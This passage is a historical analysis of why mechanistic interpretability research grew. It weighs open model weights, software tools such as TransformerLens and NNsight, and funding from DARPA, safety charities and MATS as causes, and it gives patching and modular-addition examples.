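*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) counted papers by submission track at ACL and EMNLP. The interpretability and analysis track grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, a 77.8% increase and the fastest growth among the tracks compared. This broad track includes tests of how models behave, so its growth is not specific to mechanistic work.

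In a growing area, a method's share of papers can fall even as more papers use it. If a method fell from 45% to 30% of papers while the total number of papers rose by 77.8%, the number using it would still rise by about 19%. The percentages in Calderon and Reichart's study therefore don't imply that researchers wrote fewer attribution papers in 2024 than in 2017.

The mechanistic workshops also drew many people. The ICML workshop received more than 140 submissions in 2024, according to its organisers' site. It accepted 93, a rate of at most 66%, which is not far from BlackboxNLP's 58% that year. ICML gives an attendance figure of over 600 for the 2025 meeting, which can't be compared with the 2024 submission count to calculate growth.

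Submission numbers from different years are also hard to compare because the rules changed. In 2024 the organisers refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* invited papers already accepted at ICML's main conference. Any increase in submissions between those two meetings would therefore come partly from papers that the 2024 rules excluded.

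## Access to models and software as causes

Probing, activation patching and sparse autoencoders all need a network's internal values, so outsiders can't apply them to a model that a company offers only through an interface. Most of the newer work therefore depended on language models that researchers could download. But access to these models can't fully explain the change in methods, because GPT-2 was available in 2019 and ICML had no mechanistic interpretability workshop until 2024. The release of free software for this research matches the timing better, although many of the people who wrote it were already doing the research.

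### What each method needs from a model

LIME needs only a model's inputs and output scores. Probing requires reading the model's activations, patching requires overwriting them as well, and training a sparse autoencoder requires recording a large number of them.

Some older methods also need a model's internals. Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, both in use by 2016, work with gradients or activations. Researchers could easily get these by downloading an image network or training an LSTM themselves. Few can afford to train a large language model, so access to its internals usually depends on whether the owner publishes the weights.

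Calderon and Reichart classified papers by whether their methods were tied to one model or needed only inputs and outputs. Papers using methods tied to one model made up 84.6% of those in language research and 80.1% of those in other fields. The share that needed access to model weights was lower, because this category includes explanations that a model writes for its own answers, which anyone can get by asking a chatbot.

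### Which models researchers could download

| Year | Weights available to researchers | Interface only |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERT | |
| 2019 | GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters | |
| 2020 | | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
| 2022 | OPT; BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | |
| 2023 | Pythia; Llama; Llama 2 | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | Gemma; Gemma 2; Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters | Claude 3 |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS | GPT-5 |

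Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, built the Pythia family of models for studying how language models change with training and size.

When a company offers a model only through an interface, its own researchers can still study the model's internals. By 2021 Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon for inspecting its large models, and in 2024 its researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet. A company could also let outsiders run experiments on a model's internals without giving them the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe software that could do this and urge companies to adopt it.

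### Which models the workshop papers studied

The table counts the abstracts that name a language model. It covers all 58 abstracts on BlackboxNLP's 2025 list, including the shared task and extended abstracts. It also covers the first 17 on the alphabetical list of INTERPLAY, a 2025 workshop on how models' behaviour relates to their internals. An abstract that names several models appears in several rows.

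| Model named in the abstract | BlackboxNLP 2025 (58 abstracts) | INTERPLAY 2025 (17 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 | 2 |
| BERT and close relatives | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma | 2 | 2 |
| Llama | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen | 3 | 1 |
| Other models with public weights | 2 | 1 |
| Closed models (GPT-4o and later) | 2 | 0 |
| At least one language model | 10 | 5 |

Sixty of the 75 abstracts name no language model, so the table doesn't show which models were most popular. Two papers name closed models, and both use them only for their outputs, as expected if the access argument is right. One compares systems that translate sentences into logical formulas. The other, on detecting mental manipulation in film dialogue, applies six explanation methods to DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, and includes GPT-4.1-mini only to compare performance.

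The prize papers at the 2024 ICML workshop also relied on models whose internals researchers could inspect. Two of the five used GPT-2 in experiments, Mueller's essay used Pythia 70M, and the board-game paper used transformers trained for that study. The titles at the 2025 CVPR workshop name image networks with public weights, such as CLIP and ResNet18.

### The five years after GPT-2

The release of BERT quickly changed which models researchers studied. Barez and colleagues write that transformers and BERT increased both the need for interpretability research and the opportunity to do it. Researchers could display the attention weights, and they soon debated whether those weights explain a model's behaviour. By 2021, more than a third of the BlackboxNLP papers in the count named BERT or a closely related model.

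The methods changed much more slowly. None of the 32 transformer papers from BlackboxNLP 2021 used an intervention as its main method, although their authors could have run one on BERT or GPT-2. Jesse Vig and colleagues had already used interventions in 2020 to trace gender bias in language models. Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit in 2022, three years after OpenAI released GPT-2, the model they studied. Public weights made these experiments possible, but something else must explain why so few people ran them before 2022.

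One reply is that the early open models were too weak to be worth analyzing. Mueller and colleagues argue that a mechanistic analysis generally means little unless the model performs the task well. They add that GPT-2 small is much less capable than newer models and may work in qualitatively different ways. The timing seems consistent with this explanation, since Pythia and Llama were released in 2023, a year before the workshop.

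But the best-known circuit work in 2024 didn't use those stronger models. Shi and colleagues tested six circuits for the workshop, two from GPT-2 small and four from even simpler transformers. More capable open models may have drawn people into the field, but circuit research was possible without them.

A workshop also needs an existing research community, so it would normally follow the first successful papers by a year or two. That could explain the gap between 2022 and 2024, but not the three years before it.

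### Hardware limits after the weights are public

Researchers may not be able to run a model even when they can download it. At the usual two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 small takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte and fits on a laptop. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which is too much for ten of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs) common in research, and any activations the experiment stores need additional memory.

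*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) was limited to models that had public weights and fit on the available hardware. The researchers needed public weights because they were studying internal representations. They took the latest release from each of several prominent model families and used the largest version that ran on one A100, their largest GPU. For Llama, this was the 8-billion-parameter version.

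Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the sizes of the models studied in interpretability research with those of publicly released language models. They took the 411 works cited in a survey of the field, kept the 184 papers that studied the internals of open transformers since 2019, and recorded the largest model in each. In 2019 and 2020, the median released model was 2.7 times the size of the median model studied. By 2024, it was 10.3 times the size.

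Researchers also tended to study weak models. Of the surveyed papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. Some of these scores are estimates, because the survey had no results for most BERT-style models and used the scores of similarly sized models instead. The survey also can't show how often researchers avoid closed models, because it excluded papers that studied only closed models.

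Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute the gap partly to cost and difficult engineering. Researchers may also prefer small models because they are easier to analyze and compare with earlier work. GPT-2 small, for example, has only 144 attention heads and has been studied before. For some questions, using small models may make little difference. At INTERPLAY, Li and Subramani trained probes on 16 models from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 and found much the same pattern in all of them. A word's grammatical ending was easy to read in every layer, while the word's identity became harder for a linear probe to read in later layers. This is evidence about what the layers contain, but it doesn't establish that the models' circuits are alike.

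### What the LIME and SHAP packages did

Calderon and Reichart think software also helped spread earlier methods such as LIME and SHAP, which would strengthen the case for software as a cause. Among papers from 2023 and 2024 that didn't use a large language model, LIME and SHAP were nearly three times as common outside language research as inside it. Calderon and Reichart attribute the difference partly to well-documented packages that people can apply without knowing much about the models, and complain that many researchers choose a method because its code is familiar.

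Clustering, which groups similar texts by their internal vectors, shows a similar pattern. It accounted for 16.9% of the same papers outside language research and 3.4% inside it, and the popular package scikit-learn includes it. Finding the pattern in two easy-to-use methods makes access to software a more plausible explanation, but needs also differ between fields. For example, a doctor needs a reason for one patient's result, which LIME provides and a circuit doesn't.

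Both methods were much rarer in papers outside language research that used a large language model, with clustering down to 2.6%, although the packages were as easy to use as before. Many of those papers used the model's own written explanation instead. Asking a model to explain itself takes even less effort than running a package, so this also fits the view that convenience guides the choice. However, LIME and SHAP explain a single score, so they are awkward to apply to a model that writes paragraphs.

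### Reading and replacing an activation with a hook

Most interpretability software for language models relies on hooks. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to one part of a network. Each time that part produces an output, the program passes it to the hook. The hook can save a copy, which is enough for probing, or change the output before the next layer receives it, which is an intervention.

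Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example of patching with PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks:

1. Give Llama 3.1 8B two sentences at once, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of".
2. Attach a hook to the sixth layer.
3. When the layer finishes, the hook copies the vector at the last token of "Colosseum" over the vector at the last token of "Louvre".
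4. The later layers continue from the changed vector, and the model's answer to the second sentence changes from "Paris" to "Rome".
5. Remove the hook, because otherwise it would alter every later run.

This takes only a few lines of code and no specialised library. Finding the right place in the network is harder, since each family of models names and arranges its parts differently. Mistakes are also easy to miss. If the hook copies the wrong token, the program still runs and produces a plausible-looking number.

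### What each tool makes easier

| Tool | First public year | What it makes easier |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 2022 | Reading and changing activations in GPT-style language models, with the same names for the parts of every model |
| NNsight | 2023 | Doing the same in any PyTorch network, on the user's own machine or a remote one |
| Neuronpedia | 2023 | Looking up a feature on a website, with the texts that activate it |
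| SAELens | 2024 | Training sparse autoencoders and loading ones that others have trained |
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Using Google's ready-made autoencoders for Gemma 2 |
| Prisma | 2024 | Applying these methods to image and video models |
| circuit-tracer | 2025 | Finding, drawing and testing circuits made of sparse features |

The libraries for changing activations mostly save the researcher's time. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched Llama 3.1 8B on a batch of 32 IOI sentences, the libraries TransformerLens, NNsight, pyvene and baukit all took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds. TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load a model, probably because it first converts the weights into a standard format. That format lets researchers reuse much of the same code on GPT-2 and Pythia.

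NNsight shortens the code needed to intervene on a model. In one example, setting three units of Llama to a fixed value makes it complete "The truth is the" with the opposite meaning. This takes six lines of code with ordinary hooks and three with NNsight. A related service, NDIF, addresses the hardware problem. The user's computer sends a description of the experiment to a server that already has the model in memory and shares it among many users. In tests on the OPT models, patching was faster through NDIF for models with 3 billion or more parameters. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system, needed a separate copy of the model for each user because it ran whatever code the user sent.

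Google's Gemma Scope saves researchers computation as well as programming, because it provides trained autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models. This probably helps explain why so many studies of sparse autoencoders use Gemma 2. At MINT in December 2024, for example, Mayne and colleagues used one of these autoencoders to study steering vectors. But Gemma Scope can't be the only reason, since Frikha and colleagues chose Gemma 2 for their work on leaked email addresses and trained their own autoencoder.

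Circuit-tracer combines tasks that previously required several libraries. Its developers tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters and connected it to Neuronpedia, so users can inspect a circuit in a browser.

Workshop abstracts are a poor record of how widely people use these tools. Of the 75 abstracts from 2025, only the one on circuit-tracer mentions any of the seven tools. Authors normally mention software in the body of a paper or in its code, so an accurate count would require searching those.

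### Whether the tools came before the interest

The organisers of the 2024 workshop call introductory materials, coding tutorials, open code and easy-to-use software "a significant contributor to the rapid growth of the field" on ICML's workshop site. Their examples include TransformerLens and NNsight, and they planned a hands-on session with TransformerLens. The organisers knew the field well, but they also had a stake in the answer, since one of them, Neel Nanda, had created TransformerLens and written some of the introductory materials.

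The opposite explanation is that people were already interested and built the tools they needed. Some evidence supports this. NEMI (2024), a mechanistic interpretability workshop in New England, had a talk on NNsight, and three of its 21 posters were by other co-authors of the NNsight paper. Michael Hanna was publishing at BlackboxNLP four years before he presented circuit-tracer there.

Some teaching material also appeared after interest had already grown. Ziyu Yao NLP Lab's *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models* (2025) offered newcomers a "Beginner's Roadmap" a year after the first ICML workshop on the subject, so it may have brought more people into the field but can't have caused that workshop.

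Google released Gemma Scope at the end of July 2024, just after the ICML workshop met, and circuit-tracer came out later still, so neither contributed to that workshop's papers on sparse autoencoders. Patching in language models began in 2020, before any of the seven tools existed, so the first patching experiments didn't depend on them.

TransformerLens is the strongest candidate for a cause of the rapid growth. It appeared in 2022, after the first patching papers and before the growth, and it removed a real obstacle. But the IOI circuit appeared in the same year and gave people a reason to want such a library, so dates alone can't separate the effects of the two.

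A better test of whether software matters would compare models that a library such as TransformerLens supports with similar models it doesn't. If software matters, research should grow faster on the supported models, starting when support is added. Image networks offer a rough version of this test. Their weights had been public for years, and PyTorch's hooks work on them too, but TransformerLens was designed for language models. Prisma brought similar tools to image models in 2024, and CVPR's workshop on mechanistic interpretability followed in 2025, a year after the ICML one. The software explanation predicts this order, but the same order would appear if vision researchers had copied a successful approach from language research.

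## Funding, people and research questions as causes

In 2017 the US military began funding research on AI systems that can explain their decisions to users. Charities worried about catastrophic risks from AI later helped fund research on the internals of language models. This change of funders could explain why the workshops changed, or researchers may have started asking a different question first and attracted funding afterwards. In both periods the research began before most of the money arrived, but funding seems to have mattered more in the second period.

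### DARPA's programme on explainable AI

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, dated 10 August 2016, is a call for proposals from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. DARPA wanted to help people who depend on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up an algorithm's recommendation. DARPA suggested building models that people can read, such as rule lists, experimenting on a black box from outside, as LIME does, or changing deep networks so that their features are easier to explain.

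The programme started in May 2017 and was to last four years. The table's 2017 figure comes from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), and the others come from the next year's version (DARPA, 2019).

| US fiscal year | Budget for explainable AI |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.1 million |
| 2018 | $17.4 million |
| 2019 | $18.8 million |
| 2020 (requested) | $26.1 million |

Funding for the first three years of DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) program adds up to about $47 million. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists 11 teams building explainable systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. Charles River Analytics, which led one of the 11, says its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million. Oregon State University led another and received $6.5 million, according to *OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for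 AI Research* (2017). The smallest known award, reported in Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017), was $808,450 to a member of the psychology team.

DARPA's money can't explain what the 2016 workshops accepted. WHI met on 23 June 2016, seven weeks before DARPA published its call, and the NIPS workshop met in December, five months before the programme started. DARPA had been planning the programme since 2015, so some researchers may have known the money was coming, but the programme had not yet paid anyone. DARPA was funding more of a kind of research that already existed. Its call cites LIME as an example of promising work, and the team led by Raytheon BBN planned to use Grad-CAM, which its inventors had already presented at NIPS.

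The programme didn't favour saliency maps over work on internals either. Charles River's team looked inside networks for representations of concepts a user had named. It then included or removed those concepts, measured the effect on the network's behaviour and built a causal model from the results. It tried this on a network that detects pedestrians and one that plays an Atari game. Raytheon BBN's team matched single units to concepts such as "wheels" and "handlebars", so that a program could turn a network's activations into a sentence explaining why an object is a bicycle. Both projects resemble later work on internals more than they resemble LIME.

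### Charities, training and company teams

The sums are harder to find for the later period. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, have given "millions" in grants for mechanistic interpretability. They name Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and a fund for long-term causes. That figure is too vague to compare with DARPA's spending.

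Part of the support went into training. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) as a key route since 2021 for people entering interpretability from outside machine learning. In the summer of 2024, MATS supported about 90 scholars with 40 mentors, in a programme that included ten weeks of research in Berkeley. The scholars also worked on other safety topics, such as evaluations and governance. At least five of that cohort's papers are about the internals of networks, three of them about sparse autoencoders. One scholar co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools, so some of the money also helped produce software.

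Company teams influence the field through their results as well as the salaries they pay, and grant counts don't measure the influence of those results. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that Anthropic's work often sets the agenda for the mechanistic community. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, at least a dozen follow-up papers and reports appeared within about a year, some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

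*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mix of employers. Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, compiled the review on behalf of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Of its 29 authors, nine list a university, seven list a company, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 13 list safety organisations and other independent research groups.

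Government money supported the newer methods as well as the older ones, alongside money from charities. The US government funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that lets outside researchers run experiments on large models. David Bau of Northeastern University, who leads NDIF, also spoke at the ICML workshop in 2024.

The organisers of the 2025 vision workshop at CVPR requested funding on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. Neel Nanda, a donor who had suggested that they apply there, wrote that workshops at top conferences are an effective way to introduce junior researchers to senior ones. But he also wrote that the workshop would "happen regardless", and that his money was for extras such as dinners. The main organiser, Tamar Rott Shaham, also mentioned a social dinner. In this case the funding probably helped people meet, but it didn't create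 the workshop or determine its subject.

### Who organised the workshops

If a change of employers changed the workshops, it should be visible in the organisers' affiliations. Those for WHI come from ICML (2016), those for the 2024 workshop from its own site, and those for CVPR from the Manifund request. The table counts each organiser once, by main employer or university.

| Workshop | University | Company | Other |
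|---|---|---|---|
| WHI 2016 | 0 | 2 (IBM) | 1 (Allen Institute for AI) |
| ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability | 5 | 1 (Google DeepMind) | 1 (Pr(Ai)²R Group) |
| CVPR 2025 | 7 | 1 (Adobe) | 0 |

Companies were better represented at the start than later, and the two IBM researchers also co-wrote the paper on Boolean rules in that early period. Working for a company therefore doesn't by itself lead people to study the internals of language models. Been Kim's career also supports this. According to MLconf, Kim moved from the Allen Institute to Google Brain, yet WHI's 2020 call didn't mention language models, even though Kim was still one of the organisers.

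None of the organisers in the table lists a safety charity as an employer. This is weak evidence about funding, because a university doctoral student may be living on a charity's grant. Co-authorships show closer ties to the safety community in 2024. Three of the seven ICML organisers, Nanda, Lawrence Chan and Fazl Barez, co-wrote papers with MATS scholars from that summer, and four of the seven co-wrote *Open Problems*.

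Some authors at the 2024 workshop had similar ties. Adam Karvonen, first author of the prize-winning paper on board games, was a MATS scholar that summer. Two researchers who list Apollo as their affiliation in *Open Problems* co-wrote another workshop paper, on training sparse autoencoders to find features that affect the output. These examples cover only two of the workshop's 93 papers. The submission deadline was 29 May, so Karvonen had probably begun this line of research before the summer programme, and in this case MATS seems to have supported someone who was already interested.

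WHI recruited organisers from its own contributors. The seven that ICML lists for 2020 include Kim and Kush Varshney, who founded the series, and Dennis Wei and Amit Dhurandhar, who co-wrote papers for the first meeting. None of the seven helped organise the 2024 workshop. The two groups had different backgrounds and methods, which suggests that newcomers drove much of the change, though it doesn't show what attracted them.

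### From a refused loan to the model's algorithm

Sharkey and colleagues attribute the change to the questions researchers asked. They divide interpretability into three lines of work that roughly follow the field's changing aims. Early researchers often built small models that people could read. As neural networks grew, more researchers asked why a model had made a particular decision, and developed methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to answer. Mechanistic researchers ask instead how a model solves a whole class of problems.

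DARPA's programme mostly took the user's point of view. Someone refused a loan, for example, wants to know which facts counted against them, and perhaps what they could change. Scores for income and existing debts are a reasonable answer, even if nobody knows how the model combined them. Gunning and Aha list questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", and the teams had to test their explanations on people. They compared users given full explanations with users given partial ones or none, and with users of an ordinary system. The measures included whether users understood the system, did their task better and trusted the system when they should. An accurate circuit diagram could easily fail such a test if it didn't help the user.

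Asking what algorithm a model runs requires a different kind of answer. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers return to zero at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. The trained network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this only after studying it.

A 12-hour clock shows the idea in a simplified form. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is 270 degrees and 5 hours is 150 degrees. A network can add them with a formula from trigonometry:

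cos(270° + 150°) = cos 270° · cos 150° − sin 270° · sin 150° = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

The matching formula for the sine gives about 0.87. The only angle on the clock with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock, which is the right answer.

SHAP would divide the credit for this answer between the 9 and the 5. It would give exactly the same scores to a network that had memorised every sum, because SHAP depends only on the outputs. That is fine for an applicant who wants to know which facts mattered, but a researcher who wants to know whether the network will work on new sums needs to tell the two networks apart.

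Sharkey and colleagues link the new question to more capable models, such as the image network Inception and OpenAI's GPT-3. Explaining single decisions covers most of what a credit model does, because it makes one kind of decision. A language model can write code, translate and answer medical questions, so an explanation of one answer covers very little of what it does. Sharkey and colleagues also want to detect dangerous reasoning and predict behaviour in new situations, which are typical concerns of AI-safety researchers.

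### How the name arose and spread

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps. It was first used publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. In the first article, they set out to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

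Around 2020, machine learning usually meant work on images. Saphra counted citations in ICML 2020 papers and found that more than three times as many papers cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any of the main language conferences. Some of the Circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021.

The term then became broader. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network
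- any research on a network's internals
- anything the mechanistic community produces
- interpretability research in general, especially on language models.

They attribute the last use partly to money and social life. Students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and some elite universities have student societies that discuss AI risk over free meals. They also cite Sasha Rush, a Cornell Tech professor, who observed that researchers who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability.

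Counts of the word "mechanistic" are unreliable evidence of a change in methods, because researchers can adopt the label without changing what they do. Relabeling can't explain the rise of interventions at BlackboxNLP, because those counts are based on the methods papers used. The label may still have affected which projects people chose, since a student who wants to join the mechanistic community has a reason to learn its methods.

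### Funding and the dates

The history of BlackboxNLP suggests that funding was not the only cause. Most of its papers were about transformers by 2020, before MATS existed and before the Circuits researchers began to study language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe link the field's early growth to the success of transformers at standard language tasks, which made people want to know how they worked. The workshop was among the most popular at language conferences from its first year, and ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference in 2020. Researchers therefore built a large field, and changed the models they studied, without much help from safety charities.

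Interventions became common at BlackboxNLP some time between 2021 and 2025, when MATS, the charities and the company teams were all active. Funding could have contributed by bringing in people who used these methods or by supporting work that others copied. But software and open models improved in the same years, so the dates can't show how much funding contributed.

The separate workshops of 2024 best support the funding argument. Until mid-2023 the mechanistic community published mostly outside academic venues, and many of its members had come from outside machine learning. They couldn't easily get a university grant or a doctoral place on the basis of forum posts. A training programme and charities that accepted such work let them do research full time. Without some support like this, the community probably couldn't have supplied a workshop with 93 papers so soon. The programme's 2024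 summer cohort came too late to explain the papers, but earlier cohorts could have contributed.

BlackboxNLP weakens even this case, because it attracted many papers as a new interpretability workshop without safety money. The funding may better explain why there was a second community with its own workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that mechanistic researchers preferred machine-learning conferences and new workshops, although Yonatan Belinkov had publicly invited them to submit to BlackboxNLP. Without the separate route into research, more of the newcomers might have trained in language research groups and published there.

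The money spent on the 2024 workshop itself probably had little effect on the methods and models in its papers. The three cash prizes totalled $1,750, according to ICML's workshop site. Salaries and stipends from earlier years matter much more, but the organisers' affiliations don't show who funded them.

One way to measure the effect of funding is to see what happens after it stops. DARPA's programme was due to end in 2021, but publications on "explainable artificial intelligence" in the Web of Science index still rose by more than half between 2023 and 2024. The research evidently no longer depended on that programme, though other funders may have replaced it. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that some people concerned about AI risk already question the value of mechanistic interpretability, and that the field's generous resources could disappear if that view spreads, which would allow a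 similar test. A better test would compare people whom MATS narrowly accepted with people it narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group were working on model internals a few years later.

### Problems with the research-question argument

A change in research questions can't be the whole explanation either. Language researchers were asking how networks represent grammar as early as 2016, and *Under the Hood* traced when and where a model stored whether a subject was singular or plural. Until after 2021, BlackboxNLP's researchers mostly answered such questions about internal processes with probes, not with the methods that later became standard for them.

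The old and new questions also overlap more than the contrast with the loan applicant suggests. DARPA's list included "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?", and in its 2016 call the agency wanted users to understand how a system would behave in future. Safety researchers want to know much the same about language models. The main difference is who needs the answer. A researcher can spend months on one circuit, but an operator in the field needs a short answer that helps with the next decision.

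Researchers can also use the same method to study different questions. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that mechanistic researchers have taken up gradient-based attribution again, the kind of method that Olah's term was meant to exclude. Attribution patching is one example. Someone who saw only the method's name might conclude that these researchers had returned to the old question.

The argument is also hard to test because researchers rarely record when they changed their question. Historians tend to infer the question from the method, and a question inferred that way can't explain the method. Sharkey and colleagues' history of three lines of work has this weakness, and many of the people who wrote it work in the field it describes. Olah's case is stronger, because the first Circuits article stated its aim in 2020 and Olah later confirmed the reason for the term.

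The Circuits work also had funding from the start. The researchers worked at OpenAI, which had already decided that the question was worth asking when it paid them to spend a year on the units of one image network. The charities and MATS then enabled many more people to work on that question. Their results gave funders a reason to continue, much as LIME and rule lists had given DARPA examples of what to fund in 2016. In their Manifund request, the CVPR organisers suggest that language models receive more attention than vision models because language research has been closer to safety, and because companies commonly deal with safety concerns when they build large language models.
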